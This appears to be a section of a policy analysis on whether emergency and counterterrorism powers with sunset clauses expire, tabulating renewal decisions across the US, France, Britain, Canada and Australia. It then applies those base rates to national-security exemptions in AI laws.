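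Congress then passed a resolution against unauthorised hostilities with Iran, by 55 votes to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. Trump vetoed it in May 2020. The House voted to repeal the 2002 authorisation in June 2021, by 268 to 161, but the Senate did not vote. The Senate passed its own repeal in March 2023, but a new Congress had begun by then, so the House's vote no longer counted (JURIST, *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations*, 2025).

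The annual defence bill broke the deadlock. In October 2025 the Senate accepted by unanimous consent an amendment from Democrat Tim Kaine and Republican Todd Young to repeal the 2002 Iraq authorisation and the one for the 1991 Gulf War. The House version also included the repeal, so negotiators kept it (Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, 2025). Trump, who had threatened to veto a repeal in his first term, signed the bill on 18 December 2025. Heather Brandon-Smith of the Quaker lobby group FCNL called it the first repeal of a war authorisation since the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution was repealed 55 years earlier (*Empowered and Audacious Win*, 2026).

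The bill did not repeal the 2001 authorisation, on which most counterterrorism operations depend. Task & Purpose (2025), a military news site, predicted that repealing the other two would not affect a president's ability to send troops into combat. War with Iran began ten weeks after the signing, which fits the prediction. Presidents also claim a constitutional power to order strikes without Congress, so losing one statute limits them little. Congress took 23 years to end a power that the executive no longer needed much.

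### Lauenroth's case for end dates

Lauenroth argues that sunset clauses would have limited both authorisations. In this account, security powers tend to grow because judges defer to the president, legislators avoid risky votes, presidents read their powers broadly, and secrecy hides how agencies use them. If a power has no end date, Congress can take it back only with enough votes to override a veto. An end date avoids this problem because a president cannot veto a law's expiry.

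In June 2021, only 161 House members voted to keep the 2002 authorisation, yet it survived because the Senate did nothing. If it had been due to expire that December, those 161 could not have renewed it, and the Senate's inaction would have let it lapse. An expiry date would also have helped Congress amend the authorisation. Had it been expiring in 2020, Congress could have renewed it with a ban on using it against Iran, and Trump would have had to accept the ban or lose the whole authority.

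Lauenroth expects a different result for the 2001 authorisation, because operations against al-Qaeda and the war in Afghanistan depended on it and Congress would hardly have let it end in 2014. But Congress would have had to debate a renewal, and Lauenroth thinks members would have rewritten the text to fit the threats at the time. In 2014, eight national security lawyers also recommended a sunset clause for any new authorisation against ISIS.

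One objection to expiry dates is that Congress is too dysfunctional to renew powers reliably. It sometimes fails to pass even a budget, and a vital security power might lapse the same way. A minority could cause the lapse, since most bills need 60 votes to proceed in the Senate. Lauenroth answers that the Constitution's framers made agreement difficult on purpose, and that a power to wage war or watch millions of people should need majority support. Legislators can reduce the risk by timing expiry dates carefully around elections. This answer is sound in principle but understates how arbitrary a lapse can be. Section 702 expired in June 2026 after a dispute over an appointment, though most members still wanted some form of renewal.

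The other objection, from Berman, is that an end date encourages Congress to grant too much power. Lauenroth replies that Congress overreached in 2001 and 2002 without setting an end date.

The argument is most convincing for the 2002 authorisation, though the 2021 House vote for repeal is weaker evidence than it seems. Members could expect the Senate to ignore it, and some might have voted differently if they had faced a real deadline and a president warning of danger. The argument is weaker for the 2001 authorisation. A Congress that rewrote it in 2014 would probably have named ISIS, openly giving the president the power Obama had claimed by interpretation. The new text would have been more honest but not obviously narrower.

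Lauenroth also expects presidents to interpret a power more cautiously if they know they must ask to renew it. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act is strong evidence against this. Although it always had an end date, the government secretly used it to collect phone records in bulk for seven years, until the Snowden leak.

### The default or the crisis?

The end of a pandemic is easier to verify than the end of a terrorist threat. Officials can count infections and hospital patients, and the public can see when the wards empty. An absence of attacks could mean that the danger has passed or that the emergency powers are working. In 2024 Biden renewed the emergency that Bush had declared three days after September 11, "because the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, and no one could have disproved that statement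 in any year since 2001.

| Default | Pandemic or natural disaster | Terrorism or war |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless legislators or ministers extend it | Coronavirus Act: most powers ended | Powers with sunset clauses: usually renewed, sometimes lapsed |
| Ends unless the president renews it | Swine flu, COVID-19 and Hurricane Katrina emergencies ended | Two emergencies from September 2001 still in force in June 2026 |
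| Continues unless legislators repeal it | England's lockdown law still in force | 2001 authorisation still in force; 2002 one repealed after 23 years |

Under the National Emergencies Act, the kind of crisis has made a large difference to how long an emergency lasts. The comparison is fairly clean because the Act's default is the same for every crisis. The limited emergency that suspended wage rules on federal building contracts after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lasted eight weeks. Obama declared an emergency over swine flu in October 2009, and there is no record that anyone renewed it. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years. Both terrorism emergencies declared in September 2001 have lasted decades longer.

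The threat behind Congress's 2002 Iraq war authorisation visibly ended when Saddam Hussein's government fell, but the authorisation lasted another 22 years because nobody had to renew it. Terrorism powers with end dates, such as Britain's 28-day detention limit and the three PATRIOT Act powers, lapsed even though terrorism had not ended. An end date can therefore end a power even when the crisis has no clear end, though this worked less reliably for terrorism powers than for pandemic powers.

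The burden on the public probably mattered too. Pandemic restrictions fell on almost everyone, and voters wanted them gone. Few Americans noticed the Iraq authorisation or the sanctions on Belarus, and most people the security services watch never find out. Higgs made a similar point about conscription and price controls.

In April 2020, a writer in Prospect argued that governments were more likely to keep extending their pandemic powers because the virus, like terrorism, was an invisible enemy. This was largely wrong for Britain's Coronavirus Act, because infections were easier to measure than terrorist plots. The US cyber emergency declared in 2015, which Biden used for AI, has more in common with terrorism, because hackers attack American networks every day and no president can say when they will stop.

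## How often powers were renewed, widened or dropped

Legislatures let a power lapse at six of the 53 expiry decisions in the American, French, British, Canadian and Australian cases, and kept it in some form at the other 47. However, seven of the 20 powers have ended, which is a larger share.

### Twenty powers and their outcomes

Each row of the table follows one power, including any replacement that did the same job, so Britain's detention without trial, control orders and TPIMs share a row. Provisions of one law that had the same outcomes throughout also share a row. The table omits American national emergencies because presidents renew them without a vote in Congress, and the war authorisations because they had no end date.

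| Power | Since | Outcomes, in order | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: 14 other PATRIOT Act sections | 2001 | Permanent | In force, no end date |
| US: Section 215 records | 2001 | Narrower, unchanged twice, narrower, lapsed | Ended in 2020, except for older cases |
| US: Section 206 roving wiretaps | 2001 | Narrower, unchanged three times, lapsed | Ended in 2020, except for older cases |
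| US: lone wolf provision | 2004 | Unchanged four times, lapsed | Ended in 2020, except for older cases |
| US: Section 702 and its predecessor | 2007 | Narrower, unchanged, narrower, wider | Expired in June; collection can run to 17 March 2027 |
| France: emergency powers and successors | 2015 | Narrower, permanent | In force, no end date |
| France: algorithm, terrorism | 2015 | Unchanged, permanent | In force, no end date |
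| France: algorithm, other threats | 2024 | Wider | In force until 1 July 2029 |
| France: video analysis | 2023 | Unchanged, wider | In force until 31 December 2030 |
| Britain: detention without trial, control orders, TPIMs | 2001 | Unchanged twice, wider, unchanged five times, narrower, unchanged three times | In force; next decision by December 2031 |
| Britain: 28-day detention | 2006 | Unchanged three times, lapsed | Ended in 2011 |
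| Canada: investigative hearings | 2001 | Lapsed, revived in 2013, lapsed | Ended in 2019 |
| Canada: preventive arrest | 2001 | Lapsed, revived in 2013, narrower | Decision due in late 2024, not counted |
| Australia: ASIO questioning | 2003 | Unchanged, wider twice | In force until March 2027 |
| Australia: ASIO detention | 2003 | Unchanged twice, lapsed | Ended in 2020 |
| Australia: control orders | 2005 | Wider, unchanged, narrower | End date of 7 December 2026 |
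| Australia: preventive detention | 2005 | Unchanged twice, narrower | End date of 7 December 2026 |
| UK: most Coronavirus Act powers | 2020 | Unchanged, narrower twice, lapsed | Ended in 2022 |
| UK: video hearings | 2020 | Permanent | In force, no end date |
| UK: inquests without juries | 2020 | Unchanged | Decision due in 2024, not counted |

The last two rows start in March 2022, when Parliament first treated those powers differently from the rest of the Coronavirus Act.

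The count excludes the fifth decision on Section 702 because Congress may still reverse the lapse. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes want to renew the law before January, while Senator Ron Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform.

### Counting by decision

Powers in the same law that reached a deadline together and had the same outcome count as one decision. Congress's 2011 extension of three PATRIOT Act powers therefore counts once, as does Canada's 2007 vote, which ended two powers.

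| Case | Lapsed | Narrower | Unchanged | Wider | Permanent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Section 702 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Britain, terrorism | 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 6 | 10 | 26 | 7 | 4 | 53 |

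Legislatures renewed a power unchanged in 49 percent of decisions, narrowed it in 19 percent, widened it in 13 percent, made it permanent in 8 percent and let it lapse in 11 percent. Counting every power separately at every deadline would lower the renewal rate from 89 to 86 percent, with nine lapses in 65 decisions.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Australia's 2006 renewal of the ASIO powers counts as unchanged because their scope stayed the same. But a parliamentary committee had made 19 recommendations, and the government accepted six in full and six in part, according to Vermeulen, Deering and McCarthy's *Report on Legal Understandings of Impact, Legitimacy and Effectiveness in Counter-Terrorism*. Most of the 19 concerned safeguards, so "narrower" would also be defensible. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 could also move from "wider" to "narrower". Neither change would affect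 the renewal rate, which depends less on these judgments than the split between narrower and wider does.

### Counting by power

The seven lapsed powers were renewed 20 times in total before they ended. Those renewals raise the renewal rate per decision, but in a count by power, each of the seven appears only as a power that ended.

The renewal rate compounds over successive decisions. If legislators renew a power 85 percent of the time, and each decision is independent, the chance that it survives four decisions is 0.85 to the fourth power, about 52 percent. At the rate in these cases, 47 out of 53, the chance is 62 percent after four decisions and 30 percent after ten.

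The 20 powers faced a little over three decisions each on average. With an 89 percent survival rate per decision, about 68 percent of them should have survived. In fact, 65 percent did if the three unsettled powers (Section 702, Canadian preventive arrest and the British inquest rule) all count as survivors, and 50 percent did if none do. The simple model fits reasonably well, although four of the survivors became permanent and face no more deadlines.

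The renewal rate per decision also depends on how often a law requires renewal. New Zealand's first pandemic order lasted seven days, and by June 2020 the government had extended it at least seven times, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020). If a government extends a seven-day order seven times and then drops it, the renewal rate is 88 percent, but the power lasts less than two months. Britain's five-yearly votes on TPIMs produce a similar rate over a far longer period, so a renewal rate should be reported with the interval between decisions.

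### Correcting for a small sample

French legislators renewed a power at all seven of their decisions. Taken literally, that record implies that France will never let a security power lapse, which nobody should believe after seven observations. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, corrects for this by adding one imaginary renewal and one imaginary lapse to the record. After s renewals in n decisions, the estimated chance of another renewal is

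(s + 1) / (n + 2).

For France, the rule gives 8/9, or 89 percent, instead of 100 percent. For Canada, with one renewal in three decisions, it gives 40 percent instead of 33 percent. The rule assumes that every possible renewal rate was equally likely before any evidence came in.

The correction matters less for the whole sample. It lowers the renewal rate from 88.7 to 87.3 percent, the chance of surviving four decisions from 62 to 58 percent, and the share of powers that survived from 65 to 64 percent.

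Sampling error matters more. Even if all 53 decisions were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the lapse rate would run from about 5 to 23 percent, and the chance of surviving four decisions would be between 36 and 80 percent. Since the decisions are not independent, the real uncertainty is larger.

### Famous cases

People remember the PATRIOT Act because it lasted. Temporary laws that expired on schedule seldom attract books or campaigns, so a sample of well-known cases probably overstates how often legislatures renew such laws.

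The best available evidence on whether temporary laws expire comes from Israel, whose parliament, the Knesset, uses them heavily. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws in a study of the Knesset had expired, contrary to the common assumption among scholars. Temporary laws rose from 3.5 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth.

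But the Israeli study covers all temporary legislation, not just security powers. One of these laws allowed hunting permits to reduce the crow population, and legislators have less reason to fear blame for letting that lapse than for ending a counterterrorism power. Israel's best-known emergency measure is the state of emergency declared in 1948, which the Knesset has extended every year, according to Kotler Hadari (2020) in *The political turmoil*. The Israeli study therefore shows that some temporary laws do end, but not that security powers usually do.

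Pandemic emergencies in the American states also avoid the bias toward famous cases, because the comparison covers every state. Ballotpedia (2022) reported that the emergencies were still active in 25 of the 50 states in late February 2022, almost two years after the pandemic began. Maryland and six other states had ended theirs and later reinstated them, so an observer who checked only once could have misjudged any of those seven.

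Molloy and colleagues cite the political scientist John Finn, who concluded from a 2010 comparison of several countries that counterterrorism laws expire extremely rarely. That was fair at the time, but Britain's 28-day limit, Australia's detention warrants and three PATRIOT Act powers have ended since. Lapses are still uncommon as a share of decisions, but six of the 17 non-pandemic powers have gone, which is too many to call expiry extremely rare.

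Finn also objected to judging sunset clauses by counting outcomes at all, since a clause can succeed by prompting an informed debate that ends in renewal. The objection is right about the quality of lawmaking, but it has less force here because the question is whether powers last, however well they were debated.

### Decisions that depend on one another

The 53 decisions provide much less information than 53 independent ones would, partly because 12 of them belong to Britain's chain of terrorism restrictions. A power with an 89 percent chance of surviving each decision would survive 12 in a row only 24 percent of the time, so the British restrictions may well have had better odds than average. The average probably combines some powers that are safe at almost every deadline with others that are vulnerable at each one.

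Past renewals also make future ones easier. Bar-Siman-Tov told Kotler Hadari that a legislator facing an extension tends to think there is a precedent and it is easy to approve the law again. Kotler Hadari's study of the Knesset also found members who said openly that they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it as a temporary one. These habits would make lapses rarer than one would expect from the original votes, and they support Berman's argument about entrenchment.

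The renewal rate changes little when each case is left out in turn, or when Britain's ten yearly votes are merged into one decision for each of the three powers involved. It rises to 92 percent without Canada, falls to 86 percent without Britain's terrorism powers, and is 87 percent with the votes merged. But the cases all come from a narrow group of wealthy democracies, most of them English-speaking.

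That is partly because few other countries put end dates on counterterrorism powers. When Vermeulen and colleagues searched a United Nations database of terrorism laws in 2013, they found sunset clauses only in Britain, the United States, Canada, India and Australia.

### Replacements behind a lapse

Counting every expired statute as an ending would give at least 13 endings in the 53 decisions instead of six. These would include the Protect America Act and the French state of emergency, both of which had successors. The renewal rate would fall to 75 percent, and the chance of surviving four decisions to 32 percent. The result therefore depends far more on what counts as a replacement than on Laplace's correction.

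India, which is not in the table, replaced its dropped powers only after several years, so a count ending in 2007 would have missed the replacement. Its Prevention of Terrorism Act of 2002 allowed police to hold suspects for up to 180 days without charge and had a three-year limit. A new government that had promised to abolish the act repealed it before the limit. After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Parliament amended another law to give the authorities broad powers of search and detention, this time with no end date.

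In 2010 Britain's Supreme Court annulled the orders used to freeze terrorist assets, and Parliament passed a temporary act to keep the assets frozen. That act would have expired at the end of the year, but a permanent one replaced it about two weeks earlier. Adding the Indian act as a lapse and the British one as permanent would lower the renewal rate from 89 to 87 percent.

Larger datasets on emergency law measure different things from the table. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations of emergency, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. The figure is relevant to persistence because an emergency that continues past its constitutional limit is unlawful. But it excludes lawful extensions, which make up nearly all the renewals in the table.

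The Defensive Democracy Dataset, described in Democratic Audit's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (2019), includes legal changes that loosened constraints as well as those that tightened them. In long-lived common-law democracies, changes to sedition offences were evenly split between loosening and tightening over the whole period. This is evidence against the idea that security laws only tighten, though sedition is an old offence and new surveillance powers may behave differently. No dataset yet corrects for fame, dependence and replacement together.

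### Why some powers ended

In four of the six lapses, the government had stopped wanting the power. Britain's coalition let the 28-day limit lapse, a Canadian government repealed investigative hearings, Australia gave up detention warrants that ASIO could no longer defend, and British ministers let most of the pandemic powers go. In the fifth, in the United States in 2020, the president threatened to veto the Senate's renewal bill. Only Canada's vote in 2007 ended powers that the government was clearly asking to keep. Section 702 will be another such case if Congress does not renew it.

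Disuse often preceded this loss of interest, though unused powers also survived deadlines. A visible end to the crisis helped powers lapse too, most clearly after the pandemic. An easing threat may likewise have helped end Britain's 28-day limit. Blackbourn writes in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties* that by 2010 international terrorism had killed only one person in Britain since the London attacks of 2005. But the new coalition government had promised to reverse what it called the erosion of civil liberties, so the effects of the easing threat and the change of government are hard to separate.

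Court rulings mostly changed powers rather than ending them. Britain adopted control orders after judges condemned detention without trial, and France rewrote its algorithm law after the Constitutional Council's 2025 ruling. During the pandemic, the Michigan and Wisconsin supreme courts went further and ended statewide emergencies. Michigan's legislature had the power to restore the governor's orders but did not want to, having already declined to extend them.

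Exposed abuse also led to tighter limits. Snowden's leak led to a narrower Section 215, and the FBI's misuse of Section 702 led to stricter search rules, though the same law widened the programme in other ways. Both reforms depended on cross-party coalitions, as did the defeat of Section 702's long extensions in 2026. Such coalitions can block a renewal more easily than they can agree on a replacement. Blocking a renewal ends a power only if the law has an end date, which is why that date mattered so much in 2020.

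Expert reviews had a slower effect. In 2016 Blackbourn and McGarrity predicted that politics would almost certainly decide the fate of ASIO's powers and that the reviews were unlikely to have a meaningful effect. They were only partly right, as Parliament repealed the detention warrants in 2020. There were only six lapses, and several of these factors usually occurred together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

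### From expiring powers to AI exemptions

The exemptions in AI laws have no end date, so these rates do not apply to them directly. When legislators consider a measure, they may agree to keep it (with probability k), agree to end it (e) or fail to agree (d), where k, e and d add up to 1. A power with a sunset clause continues with probability k, while an exemption continues with probability k + d because it stays in force if legislators fail to agree.

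An exemption is therefore at least as likely to persist as an otherwise identical power with a sunset clause, and the difference is the chance of deadlock. At least two of the six lapses, the American one in 2020 and Canada's in 2007, happened only because the powers had an end date. If those two powers had been permanent, 49 of the 53 decisions (92 percent) would have left the power in place, and the chance of a power surviving four decisions would rise from 62 to 73 percent.

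These figures are probably too low for exemptions. They are based on the assumption that legislators would have reconsidered each power on the same dates without a deadline, but governments rarely reopen a law just to give up authority. Britain's coalition could end 28-day detention by not asking for another order. If the limit had been permanent, the government would have needed parliamentary time to repeal it.

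The people who can remove an exemption are often those who wanted it. The EU governments that defended the AI Act's exemption in 2023 would have to vote on any proposal to narrow it. On American powers, Lauenroth quotes the law professor Neal Katyal, who called the combination of broad presidential readings, judicial deference and the veto a "ratchet-and-lock scheme".

In this respect, exemptions are more typical of security law than the powers in the table are. Vermeulen and colleagues found sunset clauses in only four of more than fifty Australian anti-terror laws. A study cited by the University of Birmingham found that a third of the 88 binding counter-terrorism measures the EU adopted between 2001 and 2013 lacked even a formal review, a weaker safeguard than a sunset clause.

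The base rate applies directly to AI powers that have an end date, such as France's video analysis. The forecast's test of whether a power lasts covers only its first expiry decision, so only those decisions in the table are relevant. Eighteen of the 20 powers (90 percent) survived that decision, and Laplace's rule lowers the rate to 86 percent. Both failures came from one vote in Canada.

The table is a weaker guide to widening. Legislators widened a power at seven decisions and narrowed it at ten, but a deadline had forced them to pass something, and bills that must pass attract amendments in both directions. An exemption without an end date has no such deadline. When the EU reopened the AI Act in 2026 for other reasons, it did not change the security exemption. The 13 percent rate of widening at expiry therefore cannot be used as a yearly rate for exemptions or as a rate for each amending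 law.

The table also misses widening that needs no vote. It classifies changes in legal texts, so it omits the secret reading of Section 215 and the spread of the 2001 war authorisation to new enemies. Lauenroth argues that a time limit restrains the executive far better than a limit on purpose, because officials can stretch a purpose through interpretation. The AI Act's exemption has a purpose limit, the word "exclusively", but no time limit. If Lauenroth is right, the exemption is most likely to widen through interpretation, and counting expiry decisions cannot show how often that happens. An end date would not have been a complete safeguard either, as Section 215 showed.
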